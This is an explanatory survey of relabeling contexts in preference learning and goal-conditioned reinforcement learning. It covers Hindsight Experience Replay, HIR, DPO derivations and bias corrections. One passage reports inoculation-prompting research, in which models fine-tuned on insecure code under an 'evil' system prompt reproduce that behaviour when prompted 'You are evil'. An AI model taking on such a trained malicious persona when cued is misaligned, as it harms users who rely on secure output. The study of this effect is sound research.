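# Relabeling the context instead of the response in preference learning

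## What does it mean to relabel the context?

Preference learning trains generative models on judgements about their outputs, such as which of two answers is better or whether an attempt succeeded. Developers use it to make language models follow instructions, and they use similar methods to train robots and image generators. Relabeling the context is one way to make data for this training. When a response does not fit the request that produced it, the developer keeps the response and edits the request so that the response counts as a success, or as a failure of a known kind.

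A training example has three parts. The context, x, is everything the model receives before it responds, such as a prompt with its instructions, a robot's goal, or the caption for a picture. The response, y, is what the model produces. The label records how well y serves x, and may be a number (1 for success, 0 for failure) or a comparison between two responses. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of training, the label is implicit because the model learns to imitate every response in the data.

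A label describes how well a response fits its context, so a response has no label on its own. For example, a seventy-word response can be too long for one request and too short for another. Changing either the response or the context can therefore fix a bad match.

### Changing the response or changing the context

The more obvious repair is to fix the response. In *SPaR*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) have a model revise its own failed answer until it meets the instruction, changing as little else as possible. The failed and repaired answers then form a preference pair under the unchanged instruction. The revisions are kept small because two separate attempts can differ in ways unrelated to the instruction. Told to write a story with a given last sentence, a model may produce Little Red Riding Hood on one try and Hansel and Gretel on the next, and those two differ mostly in plot. After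 three rounds of this training, a LLaMA3 model with 8 billion parameters scored above GPT-4-Turbo on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions that a program can check. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), an editor finds the first point where the model's reasoning departs from the instruction and corrects a few tokens there. The model continues from the correction, the editor looks for the next failure, and training targets only the corrected spans.

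Repairing the response lets the model train on the request that users will actually send, but it requires producing a better response. Cheng and colleagues found that direct revision often failed, so they searched through trees of successive revisions. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* that perfect responses become much harder to sample as constraints are added, and that a weak model may never produce one.

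Editing the context avoids this difficulty. The idea comes from robotics, where *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explained it with the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard learning algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss. But the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so the algorithm can store the attempt a second time with the goal moved to where the puck went. Hindsight relabeling replaces the original request with one that the response did fulfil. The relabeler (the rule, person or model that writes the edited context) only has to recognise what happened, and doesn't need to know how to shoot better. The drawback is that the model now trains on a request nobody made.

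### One answer and six edits

Suppose a user asks a model to "Describe a harbour in under 50 words without the word boat", and the model returns a 70-word description that doesn't contain "boat". The request has two constraints, meaning requirements that can be checked separately, and the response meets only the second.

An all-or-nothing score gives this answer 0. A score that averages over constraints gives it one half, but also gives one half to a 40-word answer with "boat" in it. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the strict score is nearly always zero for a weak model and that the average doesn't show which constraint failed. Each edit in the table leaves the 70-word answer unchanged.

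| Edit | Context in the training example | What the 70-word answer now counts as |
|---|---|---|
| None | Describe a harbour in under 50 words without the word boat. | A failure |
| Replace the whole request | Write a paragraph of about 70 words about a place by the sea. | A success |
| Delete the failed constraint | Describe a harbour without the word boat. | A success |
| Reverse the failed constraint | Describe a harbour in at least 50 words without the word boat. | A success |
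| Add a tag saying the answer failed | Feedback: too long. Describe a harbour in under 50 words without the word boat. | A sample of what earns that feedback |
| Use the original request as the mismatched side of a pair | Matching: Describe a harbour without the word boat. Mismatched: the original request. | A better fit for the matching request than for the original |
| Ask for the flaw | Describe a harbour in under 50 words without the word boat. Ignore the word limit and run over it. | Obedience to the added sentence |

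Replacement, deletion and reversal all turn the failure into a success, but they keep different amounts of the original request. Replacement keeps the least. *AgentHER* (2026) uses it to relabel the failed runs of language-model agents. One model reads a summary of what the agent achieved and writes a new user prompt that the run satisfies in full, with instructions not to reuse the failed prompt. A second model then checks every claim in the new prompt against the record. Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses deletion. It removes the unmet constraints and sets the reward to 1. The harbour answer then still teaches the model to avoid a forbidden word, but the edited request no longer mentions length. Reversal keeps a length constraint. Huang and colleagues change "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words", because they consider learning a constraint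 not fundamentally different from learning its opposite. That is plausible for word counts, but it is still an assumption about how the model generalises, and the harbour answer by itself shows only that the model can write 70 words.

By contrast, the tag leaves the original request unchanged, and the answer still counts as a failure. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) put written feedback before the instruction and train the model to reproduce the response that received it. When the model is used, they replace that feedback with praise, such as a statement that the code is correct, efficient and compact. The model therefore responds to the request plus a description of the feedback the user would like to give, rather than to the request alone.

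*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) holds the response fixed and compares an instruction it matches with one it does not, so a single comparison contains two different prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), in the last row, uses training prompts that request an unwanted behaviour the responses already show, then omits that request at test time, in the hope that the model will not adopt the behaviour as its default. This differs from reversing the length limit, where someone hopes the lesson will carry over to the original request.

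### From the label to an update

A policy π is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y given context x. Editing the context from x to x′ makes the training step act on π(·|x′) instead of π(·|x). The same parameters produce both distributions, so changing one can also change the other.

The reward r(x, y) is a number for how well y serves x. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the reward it can expect, and many of its algorithms work with the advantage, which is the reward relative to that of other samples. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, train robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They use a common version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy makes K attempts at one instruction, and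 attempt i gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

where R_i is its reward, μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable.

Suppose the model answers the harbour request four times and every answer is too long. All four rewards are 0, so all four advantages are 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update. If we delete the length limit and three of the four answers avoid the word "boat", the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The three successes get an advantage of about +0.58 and the remaining answer about −1.73. The group now provides a training signal about avoiding the word, but not about length.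 Xu and colleagues stress that all four answers must be paired with the same edited request, because rewards under different instructions are not comparable.

The algorithm also has to allow for the fact that a slightly different policy produced the samples. The importance ratio does this: it is the probability of an action (for a language model, the next token) under the policy and context in training, divided by its probability under those that produced it. Ordinarily the context is the same above and below the line, and the ratio starts at 1. After relabeling it becomes

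$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π_θ is the policy in training, π_old the one that generated the response, y_t the token at position t and y_{<t} the tokens before it. This ratio can differ from 1 before any training has happened. After the 49th word of the harbour description, the original request makes it likely that the text should end. If some 50th word had probability 0.1 there and has 0.2 once the limit is gone, the ratio for that word is 2. Algorithms of this family usually clip the ratio to a narrow band around 1, to keep single updates small.

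### Why the context's own term cancels in DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from an objective that earlier methods also used:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\,[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$$

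Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy, and β sets the price of drifting. The best policy under this objective has a closed form. It takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

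The number Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To calculate it one would have to add up terms for every possible response to x, which is hopeless for text. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the identity on which DPO rests:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last part contains the normalising term, log Z(x), which depends on the context and not at all on the response. DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser) is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Putting the identity in for both rewards gives

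$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both responses share the prompt x, so the two normalising terms are the same number with opposite signs, and they vanish. What is left needs only probabilities that the two models can calculate. The loss is the negative logarithm of the preference probability, averaged over the data:

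$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here Δ_w is the winner's log-probability under the policy being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model, both given x. Δ_l is the same quantity for the loser.

If both responses are scored under the same edited prompt x′, log Z(x′) cancels just as log Z(x) did. For example, the 70-word harbour answer and a 40-word answer that uses "boat" each meet one constraint of the original request. Under the edited request, "at least 50 words without the word boat", the long answer meets both constraints and the short one meets neither, so the long answer is clearly the preferred response. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the difference inside σ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the long answer by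 2 and lowers that of the short one by 3, then with β = 0.1 the difference is 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47.

Rafailov and colleagues generalize the cancellation by showing that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the context x produce the same preferences and the same best policy. Comparisons within one context therefore don't determine how rewards in that context compare with rewards in another. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that the term that depends on x does not cancel for a single response without a partner, so it has to be learned in training. The term also does not cancel when the two halves of a pair have different contexts, which *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) raises as an objection to earlier methods for image–text models.

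Even in the ordinary case, calling the 70-word answer the winner under x′ does not guarantee that training makes it more probable there. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, and Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, discuss how the probabilities of both can fall together while responses outside the data become more likely.

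### What reaches the original request

Users will still send the original request x, but a loss computed on the edited example has no term for x. Training on that example can therefore affect the response to x only by generalisation, through the parameters that the two contexts share. Hindsight Experience Replay and HiR also keep the original examples in the data, but these provide little training signal when every original attempt has failed.

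Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledged this dependence. They wrote that an agent may learn nothing from a failed run about reaching the intended goal, but it does learn something about reaching the state where the run ended, and they relied on neural networks to generalize from that. Training on the harbour answer could generalize in several ways. The model might get better at matching its length to whatever number a request contains. It might learn only how to answer requests for long descriptions, which would not improve its answers to the original request. Or it might become wordier about harbours, because x and x′ share most of their words.

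Xu and colleagues tested the carry-over directly by measuring success on the original instruction. A real robot that had never managed to "put the green container in the bowl" reached 56% success after 160 training attempts with relabeling, compared with 22% without it. In simulation, paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the original rewards did only marginally better than training without relabeling, so new wording is not what helps. On another simulated task, closing a microwave, success reached 94% with correct hindsight instructions, but ended at 0%, where it had started, when the researchers shuffled the same instructions among groups of attempts. The shuffled instructions therefore failed to teach the robot the task, rather than destroying a skill it already had.

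Their comparison with an older method looks more like evidence that relabeling does harm. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) for language models. HIR replaces a mismatched instruction with one that fits the output, then trains the model to imitate the result. On the robot tasks, an adapted version of HIR had a 1.5% success rate after 20 training steps, compared with 22.8% for plain GRPO without relabeling. But HIR also replaces reinforcement learning with imitation, so the edited instructions may not be the cause of its low success rate.

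The effect of an update can also stay largely limited to the context that produced it. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), a second paper on inoculation prompting, describes models trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called them malicious and evil. The models very rarely showed the bad behaviour with ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back.

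## When does hindsight relabeling help an agent reach its original goal?

How well learning carries over from an edited context to the original one is easiest to study when contexts are simple. For a robot arm, the context can be a goal as simple as a single point in space, and a program can check whether the arm put a box there. Andrychowicz and colleagues designed Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) for agents like this, which get no reward for partial progress and so can fail for a very long time without receiving an informative reward.

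### How HER stores a failed attempt twice

HER works on top of a learning algorithm with a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which training samples again and again. Each entry holds a state s, a goal g, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a goal g. The agent acts for a number of steps, choosing each action from the current state and g, with some random noise so that it explores.
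2. The algorithm stores every step with the original goal. The reward is 0 for a step that reaches the goal and −1 for any other.
3. It picks one or more substitute goals g′ that the same attempt did reach, such as the state in which it ended.
4. It computes the reward of each step again, as if g′ had been the goal all along, and stores another copy of the step with g′ and the new reward.
5. It draws a random batch from the buffer, originals and copies alike, and updates the agent's network on it.

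The relabeler here is a simple rule that takes the substitute goal from the recorded states. HER also needs a reward function that it can evaluate for any goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces this kind of relabeling to Kaelbling's 1993 work and notes that HER assumes each state achieves one particular goal. That assumption holds for positions, but one piece of text satisfies many instructions, so a relabeler for language has to choose among them.

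Andrychowicz and colleagues compared several ways to choose which states to use as substitute goals. The best was to take k random states that the attempt reached after the step being relabeled, with k equal to 4 or 8. Only this method came close to fully solving the hardest of their robot tasks. Choosing states from the whole history of training worked worst. With k = 4, four fifths of the entries have substitute goals, and above k = 8 performance fell because too few entries had the original goal.

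### Bit strings and robot arms

A toy problem shows why this can work. The agent must turn a row of n zeros and ones into a random target pattern, flipping one bit at a time. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so random flipping will practically never hit the target. DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, solved the task up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with HER. Relabeling treats the pattern at the end of each attempt as that attempt's target, so every attempt contains a success. From those successes, a network can learn to flip the bits that differ from the target, a rule that works just as well for targets it has never reached.

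In the robot tests, a simulated arm had to push a box to a spot on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG, a value-learning algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of these tasks by itself. With a bonus for visiting new states, it made some progress on sliding but none on the other two tasks. With HER, the arm did all three almost perfectly, although half of the training attempts for lifting started with the box already in the gripper. On a physical robot, the lifting policy at first succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained on exact box positions, which a camera cannot provide. After retraining with about a centimetre of noise in the observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

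In one experiment, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the arm the same target point in every attempt and counted only success at reaching it. HER still did much better than DDPG alone, so learning from substitute goals helped the arm reach the original one. The arm learned faster still when the training goals varied. Xu and colleagues rely on the same effect for their robots, which a later section covers.

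Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards for getting closer to the goal, a potentially simpler way to deal with rare rewards, but DDPG failed on every task, with or without HER. They suggest that penalizing the agent for moving the box the wrong way discourages exploration. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

### Why data gathered under one goal can serve another

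Value learning estimates a quantity Q(s, a, g): the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s while pursuing goal g, and then acts as well as possible. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. A relabeled entry pulls the estimate for Q(s, a, g′) towards

$$r(s', g') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g')$$

where γ is a discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing here depends on why the agent took action a. The maximum selects the next action as the new goal would require, whatever the agent in fact did next. The entry contributes one fact about the world, which is that a in state s led to s′. As Andrychowicz and colleagues put it, the goal influences the agent's actions but not the dynamics of the environment. A door swings the same way whatever the robot wanted from the room behind it.

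This argument has a gap, though. HER chooses g′ after seeing how the attempt turned out, so the entries labelled g′ are not a fair sample of what action a does. This is harmless when outcomes are deterministic, because a always leads from a given state to the same s′. The trouble it causes when outcomes are random is discussed below.

Policy gradient methods cannot reuse the data so freely. They raise the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed, averaged over what the current policy would do. Under g′ the policy would have acted differently, so a relabeled attempt is off-policy, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the one in training. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, correct for this with importance ratios. For attempts made under an original goal g, the gradient of the expected total reward η is

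$$\nabla \eta = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)} \sum_{g'} p(g') \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g') \sum_{t' > t} \left[ \prod_{k=1}^{t'-1} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g')}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g)} \right] r(s_{t'}, g')$$

Here τ is the recorded attempt and p(g′) is how often g′ is set as the goal in training. The product in brackets compares how likely the actions up to that reward were under the substitute goal and under the original one. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same for both goals. If the policy for g′ would hardly ever have taken these actions, the reward gets a weight near zero.

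The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because the ratios multiply. Fifty ratios of 0.9 give a weight of about 0.005, and fifty ratios of 1.1 give about 117. Rauber and colleagues found that training on this estimate was unstable, so they divided the weights by their sum across attempts, which introduces some bias that vanishes as the data grow. On the bit-flipping task with 8 bits, ordinary policy gradients also learned, but more than 400 batches later than the hindsight version. With 16 bits, they never did better than chance, while the hindsight version learned steadily. The hindsight version also learned to push a block with a simulated arm, a task on which ordinary policy gradients made no progress. Removing the ratios made learning more sensitive to its settings, a smaller effect than the theory might suggest. A later section covers ratios measured on robot models.

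### An action that gets lucky

Bit flipping is deterministic, and the simulated arm is nearly so. A small example shows what can happen when outcomes are random. Action A always reaches goal 1. Action B reaches goal 1 half the time and goal 2 the other half. The agent is given each goal equally often during training, and its policy starts out optimal. It takes A for goal 1 and B for goal 2, which only B can reach.

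Suppose the policy now learns by imitating the attempts, each labeled with the goal it reached. Of 100 attempts, 50 take A and reach goal 1. The other 50 take B, and 25 of them reach goal 1 while 25 reach goal 2. After relabeling, goal 1 has 75 successes, 50 from A and 25 from B, so the policy takes A only two thirds of the time when given goal 1.

The new policy then collects the next round of data, with more B in it than before. If q is the probability of choosing A for goal 1, the next round gives

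$$q_{\text{next}} = \frac{q/2}{q/2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q/2)} = \frac{2q}{2 + q}$$

so that after n rounds q equals 2/(n + 2).

| Round | Chance of choosing A for goal 1 | Success on goal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 83% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 3 | 2/5 | 70% |
| 10 | 1/6 | 58% |
| Limit | 0 | 50% |

Success on goal 2 stays at 50%, the highest any policy can achieve, but the policy loses its perfect solution for goal 1. A bigger network or more data would not help, since the calculation already assumes perfect imitation of unlimited data.

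Value learning goes wrong differently, by overestimating B. Suppose a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and training uses only achieved goals. B is then paired with goal 1 only when it has reached goal 1, so its estimated value for that goal is 1, the same as A's, although its true value is 0.5.

HER also keeps the original goals, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose k = 4 and an agent tries B equally often under both goals. Four typical attempts with B cover each pairing of commanded and reached goal once. The two attempts made under goal 1 give one success and one failure, while the two that reached goal 1 give eight relabeled successes. With nine successes in ten entries, B's estimated value for goal 1 is 0.9. If A were slower and discounting cut its value to 0.8, the agent would prefer B and miss its goal half the time. Taking B under both goals produces the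 0.9 estimate, so further experience would not correct the mistake.

The importance ratio of Rauber and colleagues does protect against this kind of borrowing. Suppose the policy for goal 1 takes B 1% of the time, and the policy for goal 2 takes it 99% of the time. If an attempt at goal 2 takes B and reaches goal 1, its weight as an example for goal 1 is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01.

### Averaging, then improving

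Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the decline by splitting relabeled imitation into two steps. The first averages the policies for all goals g into one policy that ignores the goal:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_{g} \beta(a \mid s, g)\, p(g \mid s)$$

where β(a|s, g) is the policy that collected the data and p(g|s) is how often it was pursuing g when it came to state s. The next step reweights the average by how well each action serves the goal:

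$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto Q^{\beta}(s, a, g)\, \beta(a \mid s)$$

In the example, the average policy takes A and B half the time each. Multiplying these frequencies by the actions' chances of reaching goal 1, which are 1 and 0.5, gives 0.5 and 0.25, so A's share is two thirds. Reweighting always improves on the average policy, but the average can be so much worse than the original policy that the final result is also worse than the original. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in some environments every further round lowers the chance of success. In their own example, with two tasks and one decision, a single round reduces the reward by 13%.

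Averaging across goals makes the estimates steadier if the goals require similar actions, and has no effect if attempts at different goals pass through different states. It hurts when attempts share states in which the goals require different actions. On a small grid with two destinations, one commanded nine times as often as the other, relabeled imitation learned a near-optimal route only to the frequent one.

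Their repair divides the average back out. A second policy, π_N, learns to predict the recorded actions without seeing any goal, and the corrected policy is

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s, g) \propto \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\, \beta(a \mid s, g)$$

For goal 1, imitation gives A and B probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, while π_N gives each of them 1/2. The ratios are therefore 4/3 and 2/3, which are proportional to the true success rates of 1 and 0.5. Multiplying a policy by these ratios and renormalizing leaves it unchanged if it always takes A. If it starts with an even choice between the actions, repeating this step raises the probability of A to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

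With longer attempts the repair needs another condition, because Q then reflects what the pooled policies do later rather than what the policy for this goal would do. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore discard a relabeled attempt if its importance ratio differs from 1 by more than ε. They prove that the resulting policy's return is within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best possible return. This guarantee is weak because returns here lie between 0 and 1. With the discount of 0.98 that HER used, the bound is 4,900ε, which is below 1 only if ε is below about 0.0002. They leave the filter out of their main experiments.

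On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved the median result by only 3%. The gain was 149% when the researchers skewed the data towards poor actions and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suspect that the usual benchmarks happen to be easy for relabeled imitation because their data are close to uniform. This seems right, and it means that good benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well the method will work in applications where some requests are far more common than others.

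### Imitating success at a single goal

Developers also commonly train language models to imitate their own successes by sampling many answers, keeping the good ones, and fine-tuning on them. The two-action example does not count against this practice. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of successes at one fixed objective never lowers the success rate. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, show that in a broad class of problems, repeating this imitation leads to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already took.

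Suppose the agent in the example pursues only goal 1, starts by choosing A and B equally often, and imitates only the attempts that reach the goal. A succeeds twice as often as B, so its probability rises to 2/3 after one round and then to 4/5 and 8/9, just as it does under the repair of Eysenbach and colleagues. B still reaches goal 1 half the time, but its probability no longer rises, because every attempt now comes from the policy for goal 1 and the data no longer include accidental successes from the policy for goal 2.

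Russo also gives the exact relative gain in success for a single decision, which is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the actions' success rates. If A always succeeds, B succeeds half the time, and the agent chooses each equally often, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the success rate rises by one ninth, from 75% to 83%. If the actions have similar success rates, there is almost no gain. For two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the way to the best policy.

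Eysenbach and colleagues had made this point in practical terms, noting that an agent with one goal that matters can pursue only that goal while it collects data. But the agent then loses most of the benefit of relabeling. If no attempt succeeds, it has no success to imitate, and attempts that ended elsewhere help only if the network generalizes across goals, as HER's network did when the target was fixed.

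Relabeled imitation also discards the fact that an attempt failed. When an agent pursuing goal 1 takes B and reaches goal 2, the attempt is relabeled as a success for goal 2, and the agent gets no signal that B failed to reach goal 1. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) calls this the central limitation of the approach and adds negative feedback for the goal that the agent missed. HER doesn't need this addition because it keeps the failed attempt in its buffer with the original goal.

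### Goals that depend on luck

The hindsight label can be a total reward rather than a place or an object. A Decision Transformer, for example, is a sequence model that receives a desired total reward, called the return, as part of its context. It trains on recorded attempts, each labeled with the return it earned. At test time, the user asks for a high return and the model produces the actions that usually went with one in training.

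Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails with a gambling game of three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 about half the time, but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The third also loses on average, and never pays exactly 1. If the data contain each action equally often, two thirds of the attempts that earned 1 took the first action and one third took the second. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17. In their words, it will do so "no matter how much data the model is trained on", because the attempts that lost are labeled with a different return.

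Their theorem states when a goal z is safe to use as a label. A policy trained by relabeled imitation reaches z every time if and only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1},\; z \text{ achieved})$$

In other words, once we know what the agent did, learning that it succeeded must not change our estimate of how the environment responded. Goal 1 in the two-action example fails this test. If we know only that the agent took B, the chance that it landed on goal 1 is one half, but the chance rises to 1 if we also know that the attempt succeeded.

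The theorem implies that the problem can be fixed by changing the labels. Paster and colleagues train a network to sort attempts into clusters that reflect what the agent did but give no information about how chance events turned out. They then label each attempt with its cluster's average return instead of its own. Winning and losing gambles both get the label −2.5, so an agent asked for a return of 1 takes the safe action.

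With this method, called ESPER, the score on the gambling game rose from −0.02 to the maximum of 1. In a version of the puzzle game 2048, where numbered tiles appear at random, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, where 1 means winning every time. The ordinary method did no better on 2048 with all 5 million frames of data than with 5% of them. But ESPER has to learn to predict the environment, and its clustering relies on training two networks against each other, which can be sensitive to the training settings.

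A stricter standard for success can make the luck problem worse. Russo illustrates this with 100 actions. One reliably yields a reward of about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but vary between very low and very high rewards. Raising the reward threshold for success helps at first, because the reliable action exceeds it more often than the others do. But if the threshold is too high, the successes come from the volatile actions' occasional high rewards, and imitating those successes makes the average reward worse than before.

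### Putting the failures back into value learning

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), from OpenAI, where HER originated, introduced harder robot tasks and listed open problems. One of these problems was to find an unbiased version of HER, according to *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021). Blier and Ollivier also worked out when the bias occurs. HER's updates are correct on average in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable, which helps explain its good record in robot simulators.

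Hindsight experience replay (HER) can fail in random environments. One counterexample adds an action to any finite environment that sends the agent to a random state and keeps it there permanently. Wherever the agent lands, HER records the action as a good way to reach that state. HER provably overrates the action for every goal, and in experiments the agent learned to always choose it.

Blier and Ollivier add that hindsight policy gradients have a similar bias. This conflicts with the theorem of Rauber and colleagues, in which a missed goal earns a reward of 0 and so drops out of the sum without distorting it. In their experiments, however, Rauber and colleagues used approximations. They sometimes sampled only a few of the achieved goals, and their variant with a baseline, a reference level subtracted from the reward, ignored missed goals even though their terms were no longer 0.

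Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, repair HER itself. They describe the error as survivorship bias: a goal gets into the relabeled data only through attempts that survived to reach it. Their method separates the goal that the policy pursues, g_π, from the goal that determines the reward, g_r, and substitutes only g_r. Let h be the probability that hindsight will select g_r as a substitute goal, given that the agent takes action a in state s, and let h′ be the same probability once the next state s′ is known. Schramm and colleagues prove that the relabeled data then distort the chance of each next state as follows:

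$$P_{\text{apparent}}(s') = \frac{h'}{h}\, P_{\text{true}}(s')$$

For B and goal 1 the fraction is 1/0.5, or 2, so an outcome that really happens half the time appears to happen always.

Dividing by this fraction is not enough, because the failures are missing from the relabeled data altogether, and no weight can bring back an entry that does not exist. Schramm and colleagues therefore draw a share α of the substitute goals at random, whether or not the attempt reached them, and give each entry the weight

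$$W = \frac{h}{\alpha h + (1 - \alpha) h'}$$

In the two-action example with α = 1/2, three of every four entries that pair B with goal 1 are successes and one is a failure. The formula gives each success a weight of 2/3 and the failure a weight of 2. The successes and the failure then have equal total weight, so the estimated value is 0.5, which is correct. In practice h and h′ are unknown, so a network has to learn them alongside the values.

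The tests show the bias in more natural settings. In a simulated driving task, HER ran the red light while USHER waited for it to change. On a small grid with a short path that had a 75% chance of stopping the robot, HER took that path and USHER took the longer, safe one. A simulated robot that throws a ball in occasional wind reached 75% success with USHER and 55% with HER. On three standard tasks for a simulated arm, where chance plays little part, the methods did equally well, so the correction seems to do little harm when it isn't needed. A physical robot navigating around obstacles reached 6 of 10 goals with USHER and 4 of 10 with HER, but that is too few trials for a firm conclusion.

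USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Its guarantee also requires that the agent can observe everything relevant about the state. The throwing task broke this condition because the agent could not observe the wind, which stayed the same throughout an attempt, but USHER still did better there.

### When chance plays a small part

Most real environments involve some chance, but less than action B. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies relabeled imitation in such environments. It proves that the learned policies and their values change continuously as an environment departs from a deterministic one, both after a few rounds and in the limit. Adding a little randomness to a deterministic environment should therefore do little damage.

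The two-action example is consistent with this. Suppose that B reaches goal 1 by accident with probability ε below one half, and goal 2 otherwise. The same calculation as before now shows that the probability of choosing A for goal 1 settles at (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) instead of falling to 0, and success on goal 1 settles at 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the policy still takes A 89% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time. Relabeling still loses the original, perfect policy, but the success rate drops by no more than ε.

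Text generation is at the harmless end of this range. Russo points out that when a language model picks a token, the next state is the old text with that token added. No outside environment can turn a bad choice into a lucky success. If a program can check exactly whether an answer meets an edited instruction, a model that perfectly imitates the passing answers would meet that instruction every time. Chance matters again when the judge sometimes passes a bad answer, or when the model acts through tools whose results vary.

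## How does rewriting the instruction turn a failed answer into a success?

A failed text answer satisfies many instructions, and a relabeler has to choose among them. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), a 2023 method by Tianjun Zhang and colleagues, avoids this choice by using only two instructions, one asking for a correct answer and the other for a wrong one.

### Asking for a wrong answer

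HIR alternates between sampling and training. The model receives a question with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and a program compares its answer with the known solution. The program keeps the instruction if the answer is right and changes it to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" if the answer is wrong, so the answer follows the instruction in both cases. The model then trains to reproduce each answer given the question and the matching instruction, and samples again. HIR also relabels parts of answers by cutting an answer at a random point, picking the instruction that fits the rest, and training the model to continue from there.

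Imitation alone might leave the model giving the same answer under both instructions. HIR therefore adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for making an answer more probable in its own context than in others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(o_i \mid q_i, p_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid q_k, p_k)}$$

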